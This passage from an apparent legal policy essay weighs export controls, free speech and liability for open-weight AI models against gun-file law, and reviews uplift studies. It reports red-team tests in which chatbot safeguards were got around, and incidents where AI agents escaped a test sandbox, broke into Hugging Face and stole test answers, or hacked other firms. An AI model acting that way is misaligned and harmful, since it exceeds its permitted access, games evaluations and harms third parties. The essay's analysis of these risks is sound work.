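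A developer that lets anyone download its weights and pass them on has published them in this sense. It needs no export licence, even if the first download is in Beijing. The Entity List and most catch-all controls don't restrict published weights either, because they apply only to items that the regulations cover, and published weights are not covered. The abandoned control on weights, 4E091, covered only unpublished weights. Under it, an American developer might have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a hospital in India, but not to post them online for anyone to download.

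A developer that approves each downloader individually or forbids people to share their copies has restricted further dissemination and probably cannot rely on the exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a release whose licence only bans certain uses.

The Commerce Department wrote the exemption and could narrow it. The paragraph on gun files is an obvious template, and a similar one could keep the weights of certain powerful models under export control after someone posts them. It is harder to say whether such a rule would prevent much violence or be constitutional.

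### A licence for the model in case B

In case B, a man downloads a published model, runs it on his own computer and discusses an attack on his former workplace. Suppose the developer had needed a licence to publish the model.

If officials had refused the licence, the man could not have obtained this model unless someone leaked it. If they had approved it, they would have had little control left. They could revoke the licence, but the copies would keep working, as the Liberator files did after the State Department's order. They could require the developer to include safeguards, but could not stop the man from removing them. An end-use certificate would bind only the people who signed it, and he could get a copy from someone else without signing. Nobody could monitor his conversations with the model.

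The reviewers would therefore have only one real chance to act, and they would have to judge both the model as submitted and whatever people might later turn it into. Officials licensing rifles for Guatemala do not have to worry that the dealer will make many more of them for free.

Export law also wouldn't stop the man if he lives in the United States. The developer could comply by refusing foreign downloads, as Defense Distributed does, and the man could still get the weights lawfully. Stopping him would take a domestic law like New Jersey's. But New Jersey could exempt people it had already licensed to make guns, and AI has no existing group of licensed users to whom a developer could safely send its weights. A single permitted downloader could also repost the weights for everyone else.

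### When other countries publish too

A recognised reason to relax an export control is foreign availability, which means that buyers can get a comparable item from another country. When they can, domestic exporters lose sales and the control doesn't keep the item from anyone. Fletcher noted that the 1990s rules had an exception for software already available from foreign sources but did not apply it to encryption.

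In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading closed models. American and European companies also publish weights, but an American licence requirement would not bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. A control on a single American model can therefore leave a foreign substitute available. In Anthropic's tests during the June dispute, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on one hacking task.

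Suppose Chinese open-weight models are six months behind American closed models. If an American closed model gains a dangerous new ability and US law forbids anyone to publish weights with that ability, a Chinese open-weight model would probably offer it about six months later. The delay could help defend against hacking, because software companies could use the time to find and fix their flaws. It would help much less against someone planning a workplace shooting, because a workplace has no equivalent way to fix its vulnerability in that time.

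The control would also push researchers and small companies that need open weights to build on Chinese models, and American officials would have no say over how those models were tested. The case for a licence is stronger if the gap grows, which the November restrictions on renting chips might cause, or if China also restricts publication. China is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it would have to agree to this separately.

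### Are weights speech?

Even a useful licence requirement might be unconstitutional. Supporters of open release can argue that AI researchers communicate partly through weights. A paper may describe a new model, but other scientists often need the weights to test the paper's claims or study the model's internals. Fletcher gave the same reason for protecting Bernstein's source code, which other cryptographers could compile and test. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court presumed that even object code is protected when one programmer uses it to communicate with another. A university laboratory that posts weights for its colleagues would also have good answers to several of Krause's questions.

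Critics of licensing can also argue that it is dangerous whatever the file contains. An official who can block any model can favour developers he likes, or models whose answers he agrees with. Developers may start censoring themselves to stay on good terms with him. Fletcher found evidence that this had already happened in cryptography, where companies avoided criticising the officials who decided their applications.

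The opposing argument is that weights differ too much from human writing to be protected as speech. Snuffle's source code took up fewer than four printed pages, and a cryptographer could read it. Training produces a large model's billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can read them as text. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares weights to object code, since both instruct a machine. It concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights.

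Krause's opinion supports them on one important point, because she rejected the idea that anything capable of communicating is speech. She borrowed a law professor's example that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to explain what that means. States may also ban the distribution of ransomware, even though a security researcher could learn a lot from it. Most people who download a model want it to do work for them.

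But Mark and Scher rely too heavily on *Bernstein*. The court left open whether object code is protected, because nobody had given it evidence of expressive uses, yet they say it declined to protect object code. Someone challenging a rule on weights could supply that evidence by pointing to the many researchers who publish findings about how models work internally. A court that follows Krause may well protect a research release but not a commercial product, even if the two files look alike.

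In *Corley*, the court upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the code could do, not the ideas in it. By the same reasoning, Congress might be able to ban the publication of models that fail a specific test for dangerous abilities, even if courts find that weights are speech.

A licence requirement would be harder to defend than a narrow ban, because it stops every covered model until an official approves it. Mark and Scher think it could still survive if the process protected applicants well enough. The encryption rules are an example to avoid, because officials could escape their 90-day limit by sending the application to the president. Congress would need to set a deadline that nobody can extend indefinitely, publish the criteria, and give developers a quick decision from a judge. The June 2026 order against Anthropic offered none of these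 protections.

### What a lawsuit could add

An award of damages comes after publication, so it is not a prior restraint. Speech defences could still matter, but Krause wrote that the First Amendment does not give "absolute protection against tort liability" to manufacturers whose defective code causes damage. Liability also applies when the downloader lives in the United States, and it does not require officials to identify the dangerous model in advance.

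The families in case B would have to show that publishing the model was careless. Since developers know that users can remove safeguards, a careful developer would remove them itself before release and test what the model could do without them. It could also host the model for several months first, to see how people misused it while access could still be withdrawn. It could leave dangerous technical material out of the training data too, and users would probably find it harder to restore that knowledge than to remove the model's refusals.

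If the tests showed the model was unusually good at planning attacks and the developer published it anyway, the families would have a strong argument that the developer was negligent, and perhaps reckless. If the developer had tested thoroughly and found nothing unusual, it should normally win. Many models could discuss what the man in case B wants to talk about, so a reasonable test might not have shown that this one was unusual.

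Foreign availability would make the lawsuit harder too. The developer could argue that without its model the man would have downloaded a Chinese one and done the same thing. The families could at least see what the model told him if the police found the conversations saved on his computer.

Suppose instead that the man downloaded a version from which a stranger had already removed the safeguards. The families would have a stronger negligence claim against the stranger, who removed the safeguards deliberately and may have advertised the model as one that never refuses, than against a developer who tried to keep them in place. In practice, though, the stranger may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money. If the families sued the developer, it could argue that the stranger's changes broke the chain of causation, and the families would reply that everyone in the industry expected such changes.

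Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it is liable as if they had manufactured it. But the directive's open-source exemption may protect a hobbyist who gives an altered model away.

The website that hosted the altered model might have more money, but in the United States it could argue that Section 230 protects it because someone else made the file. Families could also sue a foreign developer, but an American court might lack jurisdiction, and any award might be hard to collect. Like licensing, liability would therefore put more pressure on American developers than on their Chinese competitors.

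An American publisher of gun files may have less protection from such lawsuits than a gun manufacturer. PLCAA covers guns, ammunition and component parts that have moved in interstate or foreign commerce. A computer file is none of these, and a pistol printed at home may never cross a state line. If a robber shot someone with a printed Liberator, Defense Distributed might have to defend a negligence claim that PLCAA would probably have blocked if the company had made and sold the pistol itself. This reading of the Act seems to be untested.

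There is a reasonable case for treating people who publish gun files differently from people who sell finished guns. The licensing, record-keeping and background checks that come with selling finished guns do not apply to someone who posts a gun file for anyone to copy. A developer that publishes model weights is in much the same position, so a liability shield like PLCAA for open-weight models would give AI developers protection that Congress has apparently not given to people who publish gun files.

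## How much does a general-purpose model add to a violent act?

A model's weights have thousands of uses, unlike the files for a plastic pistol, which have one. AI developers can fairly object that the comparison with weapons is therefore misleading, because a restriction on a model falls almost entirely on people doing nothing dangerous.

Usage figures support the objection. Economists working with OpenAI reported in 2025 that practical guidance, writing and looking for information made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT messages. Editing or criticising the user's own text accounted for 10.6%, and programming for 4.2%. The economists did not count conversations about planned violence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts to develop weapons, but says these cases "aren't typical misuse".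 Because the report covers only the most notable cases, it cannot show how common violent requests are.

Violent uses are probably a tiny share of all uses of a general-purpose model, but most American gun owners never shoot anyone either. A more important difference is that a hunting rifle has to be able to kill to be useful, while a developer can train a chatbot to refuse to plan a shooting without making it worse at editing essays. Generality is therefore a good argument against banning or licensing a whole model, but a poor one against rules on particular things the model does.

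### One capability at a time

Export officials can already control one component of an aircraft while exempting its ordinary screws under the "specially designed" test. A similar rule for AI could cover the ability to find exploitable flaws in software or give detailed help with dangerous virus research, without restricting translation or tax advice. Developers already do some of this voluntarily. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that Anthropic has added safeguards to its latest models to restrict biological research that could also be used to make weapons.

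But the dangerous and harmless uses of a model's abilities overlap, which makes them harder to check than a component that an inspector can measure. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate. People defending computer systems face a similar problem. When the AI platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attacker's logs, and safety filters blocked the requests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* explains that the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Trusted access for verified specialists would reduce both problems, because few people need these abilities.

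Capability rules could work for hacking, biology, chemistry and explosives, but they would do little about the man in case A, who is planning to attack his former workplace. He wants to know when the building is full and how to get in. A model can answer with the same abilities it would use to help a delivery driver, so officials would have no separate ability to add to a list of restricted abilities. His conversation is dangerous because of what he has said about his plans, so a useful rule would have to cover how the developer responds to warning signs.

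### The weapon, the advice and the encouragement

A supplier can contribute to violence by providing the means, by providing knowledge or help with planning, or by encouraging the attacker. Weapons law deals mainly with the means, apart from export controls on some technical information. A chatbot cannot supply a physical weapon, so the law on advice and encouragement matters more for its developer.

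Encouraging violence can be the crime of solicitation. Under the main federal statute, a person commits solicitation by trying to persuade someone else to commit a violent federal felony, if he intends that person to commit it and the circumstances are strong evidence of that intent. A chatbot's messages might look like persuasion, but a developer that forbids violent uses and tries to prevent them does not have the required intent.

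Some laws require less, such as proof that a person acted wantonly or recklessly. Under that standard, the highest court in Massachusetts in 2019 upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text message to kill himself. Her case resembles a long chatbot conversation in that she spoke to one vulnerable person over time. But she knew him and knew what he was doing as he did it, while a developer's staff usually don't know the user or what the user is doing.

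If courts treat a chatbot's answers as speech, encouragement will also be the hardest contribution to punish. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A chatbot's agreement with a user's violent thoughts months before an attack would probably not meet that test.

A 1999 federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make or use explosives, certain other destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher either intends the information to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that this particular student intends to use it that way. The second condition fits a chatbot well, because a user may state his plans in the conversation. But a prosecutor would still have to show that a person at the company knew about those plans. The law also does not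 cover advice on using an ordinary rifle.

### A manual for murderers

The leading civil case on criminal instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. A hired killer named James Perry followed *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers, when he murdered three people in 1993, and the victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin. Paladin conceded that it had meant criminals to use the book but argued that the First Amendment still protected it. The trial judge dismissed the suit, according to Oxford University Press' *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*.

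In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997), the Fourth Circuit reversed the lower court's ruling and distinguished abstract advocacy of crime, which the First Amendment protects, from practical help that a publisher gives in order to assist a crime. MTSU's *Hit Man Manual* notes that the court relied on criminal aiding and abetting cases. No jury decided whether the book made a difference to the murders. IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case* reports that after the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, the publisher's insurer decided not to risk a trial, and Paladin withdrew the book.

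A chatbot is closer than *Hit Man* to the kind of help the court described. A book is the same for every reader, and its publisher does not know who is reading or why. A chatbot can adapt a plan to one person's circumstances, correct their mistakes and answer follow-up questions, which looks more like advising a client than publishing.

Intent would be harder to prove against OpenAI than it was against Paladin. Paladin chose to publish every word of *Hit Man* and conceded that it meant to help criminals, whereas no OpenAI employee chooses the words of a particular ChatGPT answer. Plaintiffs might do better with negligence, which does not require a criminal purpose, but they would then lose the court's main reason for rejecting Paladin's free speech defence.

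In a law review comment on the case, Fagan weighs the manual's value as speech against the danger it poses. A court can do this for a book with one subject. But a judge who weighed everything people do with ChatGPT against one murder would nearly always favour the developer, so the comparison should be limited to the conversation at issue, or to the safeguard that plaintiffs say was missing.

### What a novice gains in a laboratory

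How much a model's advice helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could have done without it. Researchers use the term *uplift* for the amount a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm.

The best laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

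Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group had a somewhat higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

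Nine completions are too few to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely.

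AI helped much more when novices worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study reports a 4.16-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer, which corresponds to a roughly 3.5-fold increase in accuracy. A novice can copy a good answer into a test, but in a laboratory must also handle the equipment and notice when the model is wrong. In Hong's trial, models often gave incorrect technical details on one of the hardest tasks.

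Neither result covers the models on sale in December 2026. Hong's participants mostly used the generation that included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and they got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the study ended. The computer-based study appeared in February 2026. Newer models may give better advice, and people are becoming more skilled at asking for it.

A trial like Hong's also cannot measure whether AI leads more people to attempt an attack. Suppose 200 people a year attempt some kind of attack and 1% succeed, so there are two successful attacks. If a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, the expected number rises to 2.8. If it also leads another 100 people to try, the number rises to 4.2. Participants with AI were more likely to begin tasks in the trial, so the effect on the number of attempts deserves as much attention as the effect on the success rate.

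### Who decides that a model is too dangerous?

Developers set their own thresholds for uplift. OpenAI first treated a product as having "High" biological capability in July 2025. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold, which concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

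Arms exporters also classify their own products, but they use a government list and can go to prison for deliberately evading it. An AI developer sets its own threshold, interprets the tests and decides what happens if a model crosses it. These thresholds concern weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, so they are little help in deciding how a chatbot should respond to someone planning a shooting.

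### When testers pose as attackers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN in late 2025 to test whether ten popular chatbots would help plan violent attacks. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, and eight of the chatbots were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. DeepSeek ended a conversation about rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

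GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes more persistent testing by government staff, who used the versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok available in spring 2026. Each platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the testers got around them with common techniques. Each platform produced feasible information for an attack in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

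Claude did well in the first test but failed the second, probably because GAO's testers were trying to defeat its safeguards. But GAO ran its test only once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), so the result does not show how often such attempts succeed. The companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

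Neither test compared the chatbots with an ordinary search engine, so the tests measured what a chatbot will supply but not its uplift. The results could still matter in court, because a developer that knows common techniques defeat its safeguards will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen misuse.

Real cases also lack a comparison group. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) describes Claude users who tried to develop missiles. Anthropic said that their test of a guided rocket failed and that they never fielded a working device. This suggests that Claude's advice did not replace engineering skill, materials and testing, but nobody knows how far these users would have got without it.

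Someone planning a shooting usually needs much less technical knowledge than someone building a missile or making a virus. The gun already provides most of the capacity to kill, so a chatbot's planning advice may add little. Encouragement might add more, but researchers cannot ethically test this by assigning violent people to a chatbot that agrees with them. Juries will have to judge the effect of encouragement from the logs of individual conversations.

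### When the model carries out the attack

An *agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal without a person approving every step. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills with their safeguards turned off. Willison (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* how the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they stole the answers to the test. No human directed the attack. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed prototype, and investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions over roughly four and a half days.

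*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes similar incidents at other developers. Anthropic disclosed four in which Claude hacked into other organisations' systems during security exercises, and Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked other companies. The OpenAI agents mainly took test answers, and no one was hurt, but an agent that broke into a hospital's systems in the same way could injure patients.

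PLCAA's sole-cause clause applies when a person deliberately commits a crime with a gun. If Congress passed the same clause for AI and a man ordered an agent to disable a hospital's computers, the clause would still protect the developer, because there would be a criminal to blame. That protection would be harder to justify than it is for guns, because the agent, unlike a rifle, might choose the method and carry out every step itself.

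If the man had asked the agent only to find a cheaper supplier of bandages, and it had hacked the hospital to get price data, there might be no criminal. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The man did not intend one, and a court cannot convict the agent because it is not a person. Without a deliberate criminal act, the clause would not apply, and the developer could not use it to escape liability. The ordinary superseding-cause defence would also fail, because it relies on the act of another person. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both the developer and the user.

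California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it was careful or that the harm was unforeseeable.

Lawyers disagree about how much this settles. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, reports an analysis, drawing on the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, that existing law already determines who pays. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, disagrees. Existing law makes it difficult to blame the software, but it is much less clear what a careful developer should have done, or how the developer and a customer should divide the loss when the customer chose the agent's task.

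Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would avoid arguments over whether a developer was careless by applying strict liability, as the Future of Life Institute also proposes. That seems reasonable for a company testing hacking agents with their safeguards off, because it chose to take the risk and exposed other internet users to it without their consent. Strict liability is harder to justify for every use of the same model, because most uses are ordinary tasks such as drafting a letter.

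A victim also has to find out whose agent it was. Police can often trace a gun by its serial number. Hugging Face could not identify the model behind its break-in until OpenAI came forward five days after the first public disclosure, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to come forward. Reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois cover incidents with more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent injured one patient, these laws might not apply, and the patient might never learn which company to sue.
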